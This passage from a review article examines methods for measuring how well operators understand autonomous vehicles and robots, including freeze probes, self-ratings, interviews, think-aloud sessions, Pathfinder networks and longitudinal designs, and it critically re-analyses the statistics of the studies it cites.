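Robb and colleagues point out that the participants were lay people. An operator who knows how such robots behave on a weak battery might work out the cause from "slowed to a stop". If so, a history that leaves out the circumstances could make experts more accurate as well as more confident.

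### Pausing the mission

In the robot study, people judged a mission that was already over. An operator also has to keep track of a mission in progress, and researchers test this with freeze probes, which are questions they ask while the mission is paused. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The researcher stops a simulation, blanks the displays, and asks what is there, what it means and what will happen next (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*). For an underwater vehicle, the questions might be how deep it is, whether it is behind schedule, and whether it will finish the survey before dark.

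The answers should be easy to mark right or wrong, and the pauses should be unpredictable so that people cannot prepare. The information should also be removed during the pauses, because otherwise the test measures how well people can look things up. In an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running with the displays on, and the researcher measures how quickly people give correct answers.

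*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 systematic reviews and recommended SAGAT as the current best practice. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. These percentages are based on the assumption that the expected differences were real.

Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, used freeze probes to study MIRIAM, the Heriot-Watt chat program. All 16 participants had worked on developing SeeTrack, the map display used alongside MIRIAM. Each participant watched a simulated mission at eight times its real speed, with the map and chat available. At set moments the experimenter paused the mission and asked a question aloud, such as "Is the battery sufficient to reach the recovery point?" "Don't know" counted as wrong. Participants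 answered an average of 85.2% of the eight questions correctly, and the lowest score was 62.5%.

After each answer, participants said whether they had got the information from the chat, the map display or both. On average, they named the chat for 6.3 of the eight questions and the map for 3.9, even though they had helped to build the map display and had never used the chat. Because they could look up the answers, their scores reflect both how well they could find information and what they had in mind when the mission stopped. The first is useful to know about a control room, but SAGAT is meant to measure the second.

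People who preferred to think in diagrams and spatial layouts used the chat less and answered less accurately, so the researchers adjusted for this preference. After the adjustment, accuracy correlated 0.72 with use of the chat and −0.58 with use of the map. With only 16 people, the true value of the chat correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

Even a precise correlation would not show that the chat had made anyone more accurate. Robb and colleagues designed the study as observational because experts are scarce, yet they also present it as evidence that adding a chat program can improve situation awareness over graphics alone, although nobody in the study used graphics alone. Participants who followed the mission more closely may also have been keener to try the chat. Wording could matter too, because MIRIAM responded appropriately to only 79% of what people typed.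 A participant whose phrasing happened to work would have used the chat more and found more right answers, while one whose questions failed would have relied on the map. To find out what the chat added, the researchers would have needed a second group to answer the same eight questions with only the map.

### Why, why not and what if

Gavriilidis and colleagues built on this method in 2024 to compare three styles of explanation, again without a group that went without. Take a vessel that is returning to its starting point after a survey:

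- A causal explanation gives the reason for what the vessel is doing: it has visited every point on its survey.
- A counterfactual explanation answers a "what if" question. If someone cancelled the return, the vessel would start the survey again.
- A contrastive explanation answers a "why not" question. The vessel is not continuing its survey because it has visited every point, which triggers its return.

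The 21 participants came from the robotics industry and universities, and all but three were familiar with autonomous vehicles. Each watched recorded simulations with all three explanation styles. Causal explanations appeared as captions, while for the other two styles participants had to select a question to get an explanation. At set times they answered multiple-choice questions about the mission, each with three options, so guessing would get 33.3% right on average. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

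| Questions about | Causal | Counterfactual | Contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle's internal state, such as sensor readings | 68.2% | 55.6% | 36.4% |
| Its position and surroundings | 46.7% | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| The reasons for its decisions | 100% | 54.8% | 76.5% |
| **All questions** | **76.2%** | **59.7%** | **69.8%** |

These percentages come from few answers. They are consistent with 48 right answers out of 63 for causal explanations, 37 out of 62 for counterfactual ones and 44 out of 63 for contrastive ones, or about three questions per person for each style. If those counts are right, causal explanations had only four more right answers than contrastive ones, and the low 36.4% is 4 right answers out of 11.

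The mix of questions also seems to have differed. The same arithmetic gives 22 questions about the vehicle's internal state with causal explanations and only 11 with contrastive ones. With the three types of question weighted equally, the totals become 71.6% for causal, 62.4% for counterfactual and 63.5% for contrastive explanations. Causal explanations still score highest, but the other two are nearly equal.

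Gavriilidis and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped because people did better than chance. But someone who watches a vessel on a screen can often tell where it is without any explanation, so scoring above chance is not enough to show that the explanations helped. The styles also differed in how they were delivered. A caption appears whether or not anyone asks for it, and the researchers suspect that the captions left people too little time to take in spatial details. The captions, as well as the causal style, may therefore have contributed to the perfect score on questions about decisions.

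Confidence ratings would have made these results easier to interpret. If people either know an answer or guess among three options, a score of 59.7% means they knew about 40% of the answers and guessed the rest. With a confidence rating after each answer, the researchers could have distinguished many of the guesses from the answers people knew.

### How far ratings and tests agree

Researchers could use ratings instead of tests if people who rated their understanding highly also did well on tests. Endsley examined whether they do for situation awareness in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*. The most common self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which operators rate their understanding of the situation, the demands on their attention and how much attention they have to give. According to Moens and colleagues'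 summary of the results, some studies found moderate correlations between SART and tests such as SAGAT, but most found no significant correlation.

That is weak agreement, but a nonsignificant result does not rule out a correlation. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study with 20 people would find it significant only about a quarter of the time, so most of these studies could miss a modest link.

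There are other reasons to doubt that such ratings measure awareness. Endsley argued that they reflect people's confidence and workload instead, and Moens and colleagues cite studies in which SART scores rose with both. Ratings collected after a mission may also depend on how it ended, since people who succeed tend to conclude that they knew what was going on. In one study that scored the accuracy of people's answers separately from their confidence, those with higher SART scores tended to be more confident but less accurate.

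Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018) developed a similar method in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*. People mark statements about the situation as true or false and say how confident they are. The scoring distinguishes between how well people tell true statements from false ones and how readily they call statements true. In *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity*, a study of 22 firefighters, average accuracy and confidence scores were almost identical, at 46.4 and 47.2. These averages could match even if the firefighters who knew least were the most confident, so they don't show that individual firefighters could judge their own knowledge.

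Summary figures can also exaggerate a mismatch between confidence and test scores. In *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)*, a 2025 study of 40 nurses who decide which patients to treat first, only 10% achieved a "good" score, while half were very or extremely confident. But a good score required all four answers to be right, and the nurses got 58% of the answers right on average.

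Most of this evidence concerns situation awareness, and the results could differ for ratings of a mental model. Operators might be better at judging whether they know why a vehicle does something than whether they have noticed everything on the map. But in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, people rated their understanding of an AI system above the midpoint of the scale and then scored little better than chance on a test of it, so there is no obvious reason to expect ratings of a mental model to be more accurate.

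### The case for self-ratings

Self-ratings are cheap and quick to collect. Researchers can reuse the same statements for different vehicles, whereas test questions require an analysis of each mission and a reliable record of what happened. More importantly, self-ratings do not interrupt the work. Researchers can freeze a simulation to ask test questions, but a real vehicle keeps moving while its operator answers, and blanking the operator's screen would be dangerous. Green and colleagues, writing for people who test military equipment under realistic conditions, consider neither method better in general because the two capture different information, but they advise against relying on ratings when situation awareness is critical to the system.

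Test scores also correlate only weakly with performance. Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers on situation awareness and performance, covering ten measures. The average correlation was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance, and plausible values for individual results ranged from −0.15 to 0.60. Published evidence may also overstate this link. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting results by statistical significance, which makes the link look stronger than it is.

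People act on what they believe they know, so if self-ratings mainly measure confidence, they may also predict something that tests miss, namely whether an operator will ask for help. Laboratory experiments support this. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, people judged the colour of a display and could choose to see it again before giving a final answer. They asked for another look more often in conditions where their confidence was lower, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and response time.

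The link seems to hold even when confidence is a poor guide to the truth. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which French participants judged whether news headlines were true. The less confident they were, the more willing they were to pay a small fee for information that would settle the question. Because their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, a test score would have been a poor way to predict who would pay.

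If reading a history of the robot's actions makes an operator more confident but not more accurate, the operator may be less inclined to ask why it stopped. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* raises the general possibility that overconfident people look for less information and so keep their wrong answers, but reports that little evidence had addressed this directly as of its publication in 2024.

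There is less evidence about interventions, and it concerns their quality more than their frequency. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people with different levels of experience supervised exploring robots and could intervene. On average, novices rated their confidence in intervening at 7.0 and experts at 6.8, while people with intermediate experience rated theirs at only 4.2. But the novices' interventions led to worse results than those of more experienced people, and in some scenarios the robot would have done better without them. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave these confidence ratings. If the ratings are typical, a manager who used confidence to decide which operators could intervene would trust novices as much as experts.

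A more direct study would be fairly easy to run with the Heriot-Watt group's software. While the vehicle is spiralling, an operator could choose a cause and rate their confidence in it. The software would then record whether the operator questions MIRIAM, sends the abort command or does nothing. If confidence predicts what operators do next and accuracy predicts whether that is the right choice, researchers have good reason to measure both.

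## What a list of statements leaves out

Tests and ratings both depend on the researcher having thought of the right questions. An operator might answer every question about GPS fixes and batteries correctly and still believe that the vehicle comes up whenever a ship passes overhead. If no statement mentions passing ships, the researcher will not discover this belief, even if it is the operator's only reason for leaving the spiralling vehicle alone.

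Drivers hold beliefs that are hard to foresee. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of partly automated cars, most of them Teslas. One driver thought the car stops in busy streets because it senses too many things at once. Another thought the car can't keep going on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota because it has too little to sense. A third had noticed that the car avoids only things that look like traffic cones. An engineer's list of statements about sensors, lane markings and weather could miss all of these beliefs.

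### Gaps and contradictions

People may give the same rating whether they have a weak belief or none at all. Two operators might both answer 5 to the statement "If the vehicle fails to get a GPS fix, it dives and carries on." One saw this happen once and half remembers it. The other has never considered that a fix could fail, but decides on the spot that carrying on sounds sensible. During a mission, the first operator will expect the dive and notice if it doesn't come. The second had no expectation until reading the statement, which is the intrusion that Rouse and Morris feared, and may answer 6 the next time because the idea has become familiar. A "don't know" option would identify the second operator's answer as a guess only if the operator realised it was one.

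In an interview, a person can admit to not knowing something and then guess at it in the same answer. A driver in Perry and Ammari's study said he did not know what triggers phantom braking, which is sudden braking for no visible reason, then suggested that the front camera might be seeing an illusion of a hole in the road. If he had rated the statement "The camera mistakes shadows for holes", he might have given it a 5, and the researcher would not have known that he had just made up the explanation.

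Contradictions are harder to detect, because people can hold incompatible beliefs without noticing. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of research on software users from the 1980s, describes even experienced users' models as inconsistent and notes that one person can have several models of the same system.

Suppose an operator has seen the vehicle surface by itself in open water after losing contact with the shore, and believes it will do so there again. The operator also believes a colleague who said that it never surfaces without a command in a harbour. The software actually brings the vehicle up in both places. Asked about each place separately, the operator rates "The vehicle will surface if it loses contact" at 7 for open water and 1 for the harbour. The average score is 0, the same as for an operator who has no idea and answers 4 both times. But the unsure operator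 will hesitate in both places, while the first will act confidently in both and be wrong in the harbour.

A single statement that mentions no place is worse. The operator may think of open water the first time and answer 7, then read an explanation that happens to mention a harbour and answer 1. The change score would be −6, even though the operator's beliefs about open water and harbours have not changed.

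People also mix up their beliefs about one vehicle with their beliefs about others, as Norman observed. A driver who agrees that "the car slows down for a stopped vehicle ahead" may be thinking of their car at home. An interviewer can find this out by asking where the driver learned that the car does this.

### Interviews about what the car would do

For *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) questioned ten people in Iowa who had commuted in a Tesla Model S for a working week. They used Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises, only on a divided highway. All ten already had cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle in front.

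After the week, nine of the ten took part in an interview. The researchers asked "What does the car do if...?" about situations they had collected from driving forums, news reports and accounts of Tesla crashes. They followed up with questions such as "Why do you think so?" and "Where did you learn this?"

Eight of the nine drivers said that nobody should use the system on an icy road, mostly because the car would not see the lane markings. The other thought that the car could probably detect ice and switch off its automatic steering. More drivers were wrong or unsure about city driving. Two correctly said that the car would not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights, two did not know, and four thought that it could handle all of these. The remaining driver thought that the car could get round a roundabout and stop at a red light, but would not respond to an intersection because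 there are no markings to follow. These beliefs seem inconsistent, since traffic lights usually stand at intersections, and a total score would not have shown this.

Salehi and colleagues conclude that the drivers understood Autopilot well overall, with some dangerous exceptions. That is generous for the city questions, which only two of nine drivers got right. But the drivers had not used Autopilot in a city, and their two training sessions covered how to operate the car, not these situations, so they were guessing from what they knew about highways. The researchers acknowledge that they held no interviews before the week of driving, so the answers can't show what people learned from it.

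Interviewers get reasons and sources as well as answers, but someone then has to interpret the transcripts. Salehi and colleagues looked for signs of misuse (relying on the system where it does not work) and disuse (rejecting its help where it would be useful). A second person coded the transcripts independently, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

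kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of passages and would have agreed on 33% by chance, kappa is 0.57 / 0.67 = 0.85. A high value means that the coders interpreted the transcripts similarly, but they could still both misunderstand a driver.

### Thinking aloud while the car drives

Interviewees have to imagine or remember a situation, whereas people who think aloud comment on it as it happens. *Exploration of Smart Infrastructure for Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiegand, 2020) describes a study in which 26 people sat in a simulated self-driving car and went through 17 puzzling scenes, such as a stop at a green light. The scenes came from online reports of rides in real self-driving cars. Participants said what they noticed and why they thought the car was behaving that way, and could press a button whenever they wanted an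 explanation.

The remarks included beliefs that few researchers would put on a list, such as that the car might be "afraid of the other vehicles". One participant decided that the car always had trouble at the same intersection. The scenes were unrelated, but the simulator reused three settings, which may have encouraged this belief. People who blamed a faulty sensor early on tended to keep doing so.

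Thinking aloud also reveals gaps in people's understanding. Wiegand and colleagues coded 131 remarks as cluelessness, for example when someone said it was impossible to understand why the car was standing still. Presses of the button gave similar information without coding, since a person who presses it wants an explanation they don't have. At least half the participants pressed it in 14 of the 17 scenes.

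The researchers had to sort 2,499 statements under 37 headings. They first coded a few participants' statements independently, compared the results and revised the headings, then divided up the rest. Their agreement on the participants they compared, measured by kappa, was 0.86. About 44% of the statements expressed feelings or judgements, such as annoyance at the car's driving, and only 21% concerned the reasons for what the car did. Another 163 statements, or 7%, came under a separate heading for mental models of the car, but Wiegand admits that this heading overlapped with those for reasons.

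### Diagrams and predictions

Drawing a concept map takes more effort from the operator but leaves less for the researcher to interpret. The operator writes down concepts such as "GPS fix", "battery" and "surfacing", and connects them with labelled arrows. The researcher then turns each arrow into a short proposition, such as "a GPS fix requires surfacing", and compares the propositions with an expert's.

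In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) break an expert's explanation of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. They suggest using the percentage of these that also appear in the user's explanation as a sign of how complete the user's mental model is.

That percentage doesn't account for false beliefs. If an expert has six propositions about the spiral and an operator draws five, three of which match the expert's, the operator's model is 50% complete. The other two might be false beliefs, such as that a low battery causes every ascent and that the vehicle can't dive again without a command, but the percentage would be the same without them. A researcher should therefore also report how many of the operator's propositions are correct, here three out of five.

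Giving operators a half-finished diagram to complete saves time and makes their answers easier to compare. But it has the same main weakness as a list of statements, because it may include concepts that are new to the operator.

A prediction task starts from the vehicle's behaviour instead. The researcher pauses a recording and asks the operator what the vehicle will do next, why, and how confident they are in the prediction. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking for both the reason and the confidence rating. They describe experiments in which people watched a replay of a strategy game between two software agents. After every few decisions, the researchers paused the game and asked what an agent would do. They then resumed the game, paused it again, and asked people to describe what the agent had done and explain why.

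A researcher can find out which rule a person is using by choosing the cases carefully. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes a study in which experienced calculator users predicted what the display would show after various key presses. Their answers implied that some expected the calculator to work out a result after every number, some after an operation such as plus, and some only after the equals key. Asking for one prediction in open water and another in a harbour would expose the contradiction between the operator's two beliefs about lost contact.

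Operators can make the right prediction for the wrong reason, so the explanation matters. If the battery is low and a GPS fix is due, operators who think either one makes the vehicle surface will predict that it surfaces. Showing people what happened next also teaches them about the vehicle. The same review mentions people learning to use a programmable robot who accepted false beliefs about it until their predictions failed. A researcher who wants to measure beliefs without correcting them has to stop the recording before the outcome.

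### Deciding what operators should know

Before marking a diagram as complete, a researcher has to decide how much of an expert's knowledge an operator needs. Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, did this for self-driving cars by building a "target mental model", the knowledge that an explanation should give people. They first found out how experts describe such a car, then compared this with descriptions from 16 non-experts in a driving simulator. The paper reports eight interviews, while Wiegand's thesis describes a focus group of six experts.

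The non-experts, employees of a research institute, mentioned many of the same components as the experts, such as sensors and route planning, but in less detail. Some also thought the car could do more than it can, for example "foresee dangers". The researchers left such mistakes out of the target model. They also left out maps and the combining of sensor data, which both groups had mentioned, because users gave them low priority. The target therefore reflects the researchers' judgement as well as the interviews, and Wiegand writes that it still needs testing.

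The same 16 people tried an explanation display. They watched a video and counted the people in it while the simulated car drove. In one scene, the car slowed because of a deer behind a tree. In the other, it stopped at a green light because an emergency vehicle was approaching out of sight. Participants said what had happened, looked at the display with up to nine elements, removed those they did not need, and then said again what had happened.

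The researchers graded each answer from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (predicting what might happen next). The average rose from 0.81 to 1.81 for the deer and from 0.88 to 2.06 for the green light. Participants found the detected objects and their predicted movements most useful and the sensor symbols least useful. The researchers still kept sensors in the target model because people had often mentioned them when describing how the car works.

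People evidently learned from the display why the car had slowed or stopped. But they had been busy counting and may have missed the deer, and no comparison group looked at the road again without the display. Also, the grades measure situation awareness rather than knowledge of how the car detects deer.

### From ratings of pairs to a network

Researchers can also ask people to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related and work out a network from the ratings. This avoids coding by judges and doesn't require anyone to draw. Pathfinder network analysis does it in four steps:

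1. The researcher chooses the concepts. With *n* concepts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 concepts give 28 pairs and 20 give 190.
2. The operator rates every pair, and the researcher converts the ratings to distances, with closely related concepts a short distance apart.
3. Software removes each direct link for which there is a shorter route through other concepts.
4. The researcher compares the remaining links with those in an expert's network.

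The third step depends on how the software measures a route. For a route with links of length w₁ to w_k, the weight is

W = (w₁^r + w₂^r + … + w_k^r)^(1/r)

If r is 1, W is the sum of the link lengths. Researchers usually set r to infinity, which makes W the length of the longest link. They also usually allow routes with any number of links.

Suppose an operator's ratings put "surfacing" and "GPS fix" at a distance of 1, "GPS fix" and "position error" at 2, and "surfacing" and "position error" at 2.5. With r at infinity, the route through "GPS fix" has a weight of 2, less than the direct link's 2.5, so the direct link disappears and "GPS fix" connects the other two in a chain. With r at 1, the route would have a weight of 3 and the direct link would stay.

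The similarity of two networks is the number of links they share divided by the number of distinct links across both. It runs from 0 for no shared links to 1 for identical networks. If an operator's network has 10 links, an expert's has 9, and they share 5, their similarity is 5 / (10 + 9 − 5) = 0.36.

### NASA's test with a simple autopilot

In *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, Politowicz, Sato and colleagues tried the method for NASA in 2022. NASA was interested in future operators of advanced air mobility, which is planned air transport that uses highly automated aircraft, but the participants were 48 undergraduates who received course credit.

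Participants spent about four minutes reading 13 slides on a fictitious autopilot. The first ten slides were the same for everyone. In the last three, the advanced group read that the autopilot could change speed, and that an intruding aircraft's colour and the angle of the encounter could cause collision avoidance to fail. The basic group instead read about topics such as the economics of air mobility.

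Participants then rated eight concepts, including "autopilot", "collision avoidance", "encounter angle" and "landing gear", which neither set of slides had mentioned. One concept at a time appeared in the centre of a target on the screen, and participants placed the other seven nearer or farther away. Each pair therefore got two ratings, which the researchers averaged. Finally, participants answered ten true-or-false questions, four of them about material only the advanced group had seen.

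| Measure | Basic | Advanced | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links shared with the expected network | 4.42 | 5.21 | .031 |
| Similarity to the expected network | 0.32 | 0.37 | .087 |
| Similarity to others in the same group | 0.30 | 0.35 | .001 |
| Coherence of the ratings | 0.25 | 0.37 | .238 |
| Total links | 10.54 | 11.50 | .190 |
| Right answers out of ten | 5.33 | 6.33 | .035 |

The "expected network" was the researchers' own summary of the advanced slides, not an expert's model. Judging by their figures, it had about eight links. Someone who placed links at random would share about three of them, so both groups did better than chance. The advanced group's lead of 0.79 shared links is partly because its networks had more links, which would produce a lead of about 0.27 by chance. The groups did not differ significantly on the similarity score, which penalises extra links.

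Politowicz and colleagues found the clearest difference in how similar people's models were within each group, and concluded that the extra slides had made the models more alike. The p-value of .001 is too low, because the test treats people's scores as independent. Each score is the average of comparisons with everyone else in the group, so the comparison between any two people counts towards both their scores. The researchers could have avoided this by repeatedly reassigning people to the groups at random and counting how often the difference was at least as large. Agreement within a group also doesn't show that its members are right, since a misleading slide would make their models more alike too.

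Coherence measures whether a person's ratings fit together. If someone rates surfacing as close to GPS fixes, and GPS fixes as close to position errors, they should not rate surfacing as very far from position errors. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and values below 0.15 may mean that a person does not understand the concepts. Both groups averaged above 0.15, but 10 of the 24 people in the basic group and 5 of the 24 in the advanced group fell below it. A low value could reflect contradictory beliefs or careless ratings, and a person whose beliefs are consistently wrong can still score high.

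The test scores suggest that neither group learned much. Guessing would give five right answers out of ten, and the basic group averaged 5.33. Politowicz and colleagues recommend a study that also measures performance with the autopilot, which would show whether the small differences between the networks matter.

The most worrying result for measuring change is that participants gave different ratings to more than half the pairs when they saw them a second time, minutes after the first and with no explanation in between. The two ratings differed by 0.8 points on average. An operator's before-and-after networks would therefore differ somewhat even if the explanation had no effect, so a study of explanations would need a control group that rates the pairs twice without an explanation.

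The links also show little about how two items are related. An operator who thinks the vehicle surfaces to get a GPS fix will rate surfacing and getting a fix as closely related. So will an operator who thinks the vehicle surfaces for some other reason and takes a fix because it is already at the surface. In a labelled diagram, these two operators would draw different arrows.

### Combining interviews with ratings

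None of these methods is clearly better than the others. Politowicz and colleagues summarise a 1995 comparison by Rowe and Cooke, in which people tried to find faults in a system. Ratings of related pairs predicted how well people did, and so did interviews in which they listed the system's parts and connections from memory. The comparison also included thinking aloud and drawing diagrams. Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method, because people who do well on one do not always do well on another. They cite a study in which users who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions.

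They also think that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for such tasks. If the quality of those people's mental models matches their performance, later studies can measure performance alone. That would make open methods practical even with operators, who are scarce. But 12 interviews can miss a belief. If one operator in five holds it and always mentions it when interviewed, the chance that none of the 12 mentions it is 0.8¹², or 7%. If only one in ten holds it, the chance is 0.9¹², or 28%.

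Interviews are a poor way to measure a change over half an hour. Perry and Ammari's lasted between 45 and 90 minutes each. Even with shorter interviews, an operator who has just described the vehicle's battery rules is unlikely to repeat them ten minutes later, so they may still hold a belief that they leave out of the second interview. According to research that Hoffman and colleagues review, explaining something in one's own words also improves understanding, so the first interview might improve the operator's understanding even without the vehicle's explanation.

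A practical compromise is to interview one group of operators, draw statements about particular situations from the interviews, and have a second group rate them before and after the explanation. Each time, the second group should answer an open question, such as "What is the vehicle doing, and why?", before seeing the statements, which could suggest answers.

The second open answer can also reveal a misunderstanding that the explanation caused. An operator who reads that the vehicle is surfacing "to improve the quality of the survey data" might conclude that it sends the data ashore from the surface. If nobody in the interviews had read that explanation, this belief would probably not be on the list.

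## Understanding that changes over weeks of use

Operators supervise the same vehicle for months or years, but most of the experiments described so far lasted two hours or less. Their results don't show how long people remember an explanation, or what they later work out for themselves. Researchers can find out by measuring the same people over several weeks, though any difference between two scores then has more possible causes.

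Suppose an operator answers 70% of a set of test questions about the vehicle correctly in March and 55% in May. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The operator has forgotten part of what they knew, as Norman observed of people who have not used a system for some time.
- The operator has learned the wrong thing from experience. After twenty missions on which the vehicle surfaced only for GPS fixes, they may have concluded that it never surfaces for any other reason.
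- The vehicle has changed. New software arrived in April, and some answers that were right in March are now wrong.
- The difference is measurement error. The operator guessed luckily in March and unluckily in May.

The remedy for a drop depends on its cause. An operator who has forgotten needs a reminder, one who has drawn a wrong conclusion needs a better explanation, and one whose vehicle has new software needs to know what changed. No remedy is needed if the drop is only measurement error.

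### A schedule that separates the causes

A test before the explanation and another a month later can't separate these causes. The researcher also has to test operators twice before anyone gets an explanation, and again right after it. The study needs two groups of operators, one that supervises missions with the vehicle for the following month and one that does different work. The scores below are invented.

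| When | Operators who use the vehicle | Operators who do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, no explanation yet | 50% | 50% |
| Tuesday, still no explanation | 52% | 52% |
| Tuesday, right after the explanation | 75% | 75% |
| Four weeks later | 72% | 60% |
| The same answers, marked for new software | 62% | 50% |

Practice with the questions accounts for about 2 points of the gain, and the explanation accounts for most of the next 23. Operators who did not use the vehicle afterward lost 15 points through forgetting. Those who used it lost only 3, so experience made up for 12 points. A researcher who tested only the operators who used the vehicle would have concluded that people forget very little.

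For the last row, the researcher re-marks the four-week answers without a further test, using the correct answers for software that arrived that morning. Scores fall by 10 points in both groups, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

The repeat on Tuesday also shows how much individual scores vary by chance. If a typical operator's score moves up or down by 10 points overnight, a 10-point drop over four weeks is weak evidence that the operator's understanding has worsened. The interval needs to be long enough that people don't remember their answers, as they would after ten minutes, but short enough that their understanding is unlikely to have changed, as it might after a month. Using two sets of questions about the same features, with half the operators getting each set first, makes remembered answers less of a problem.

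Tests can also slow forgetting, because people go over the material when they answer and may look things up afterwards. A few operators should therefore hear the explanation and take only the final test. If they do worse on it than the others, the earlier tests probably helped the others remember.

*Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2025) used part of such a schedule. Its 29 participants filled in a questionnaire before they had any information about a self-driving system for motorways, again after a short instructional video, and a third time after a drive in real traffic. With the questionnaire after the video, researchers can separate what the instruction taught people from what the drive added, which they can't do with NHTSA's two forms.

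### Five weeks with a hospital robot

*Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) compared rated and tested understanding over a much longer period. For five weeks, a robot patrolled the rooms of a rehabilitation unit that mostly treated elderly patients. It sent an alert to the nursing staff's phones when it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. It also reported its own failures, such as getting lost. During some alerts, staff could press a button marked "explain me more". The robot entered rooms 7,656 times, so the staff had many chances to see it at work.

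Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants completed a total of 105 questionnaires. They answered one before a hands-on tutorial, one right after it, and then one each week they were on duty. Each questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions about the robot, with five options each. After each answer, participants rated how sure they were from 1 to 7 and said how they knew. The researchers converted ratings and answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so a rating of 4 became 0.5 and a right answer counted as 1. Guessing would give an average test score of 0.2.

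Each rating measures only confidence in a single answer, but the average of the ratings correlated 0.80 with a general rating of "my level of understanding of the robot" on the same form. People who felt sure of their answers evidently also tended to feel that they understood the robot.

Nineteen people answered both before and after the tutorial.

| Features | Measure | Before | After | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
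| Covered in the tutorial | Rated understanding | 0.14 | 0.53 | < .001 |
| Covered in the tutorial | Tested understanding | 0.13 | 0.42 | < .001 |
| Not covered | Rated understanding | 0.16 | 0.41 | < .001 |
| Not covered | Tested understanding | 0.24 | 0.30 | .37 |

The tutorial made people surer about features it had not covered. This is the best evidence in the study because the same people answered the same questions twice within one session, with no time to forget anything. However, their average rating for those features rose only from about 2 to about 3.5 on the original scale, which is still below the midpoint, so they had become less unsure but not confident. The test scores are consistent with 18 correct answers out of 76 before the tutorial and 23 afterwards, and a study with 19 people would usually miss a real improvement of that size. Nobody took the questionnaire twice before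 the tutorial, so some of the rise in ratings may have come from seeing the questions again.

For the weeks of use, Gebellí and colleagues sorted the questions differently. They now counted a feature as learnable if people could have learned about it from the tutorial, from watching the robot, or from an explanation they had requested. They measured use by how long people were logged in to the robot's app, and correlated this time with both kinds of understanding.

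| Features | Rated understanding | Tested understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learnable | 0.62 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Not learnable | 0.30 | −0.40 |

People with more hours of use were surer of their answers about features they could not have learned about, and got more of those answers wrong. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot works in ways people do not intuitively expect, and that nothing corrected users' false beliefs. Consistent with this, even in later weeks many participants who were moderately sure of an answer said they had guessed it.

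### How far the hospital results can be trusted

The correlations with hours of use are weaker evidence than the tutorial results. They rest on 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people, and many people answered several times. If those questionnaires held only as much information as 31 independent ones, the correlation of −0.40 would still be significant at the 5% level but the one of 0.30 would not. (Even for 67 independent questionnaires, a correlation of 0.30 gives a p-value of about .014, not the .004 that the paper reports.)

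The correlations also mix changes within one person with differences between people. A nurse who is comfortable with technology may log in more and feel more confident in every answer from the first week on. Such differences between nurses would produce a positive correlation even if no rating changed.

Gebellí and colleagues also compared people who had worked alongside the robot for up to a week with people who had done so for at least a month. If use gradually made people's beliefs worse, the second group should have scored lower on the test. But average scores for features that were not learnable were similar, at 0.20 in the first group and 0.17 in the second (p = .83), both about what guessing would give. The correlation of −0.40 is therefore probably due largely to differences between frequent and occasional users. Ratings for the same features were higher in the second group (0.45,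 compared with 0.27 in the first), but this difference was not significant either (p = .12).

The statistics for this comparison are also puzzling. The paper gives group sizes of 23 and 28 and a standardised difference of 0.77 for those ratings, which should produce a p-value of about .01. The results of all four comparisons would fit groups of about nine, so the tests may have used fewer scores than the paper states.

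Participants came and went because of shifts and holidays, and on average 15 of the 31 filled in each round of questionnaires. If the staff who liked the robot were present in the last weeks and the sceptics were on leave, the average rating would rise without anyone becoming surer. A researcher can avoid this by following only people who answered in both the early and the late rounds, but here that would have left very few.

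The questions behind the scores also varied from person to person. Once people had worked with the robot, the only features that could still count as "not learnable" were how it detects a standing person and how it detects a closed door. Each of these moved to the other category for anyone who had requested a related explanation. Heavy users had more chances to do so, and those whose answers stayed in the "not learnable" category had used the robot for many hours without requesting one. They may have been less curious about how it works from the beginning. Both questions are also about structural understanding, while the other four are about what the robot does or what to do with it, so comparing the two categories partly means comparing two kinds of knowledge.

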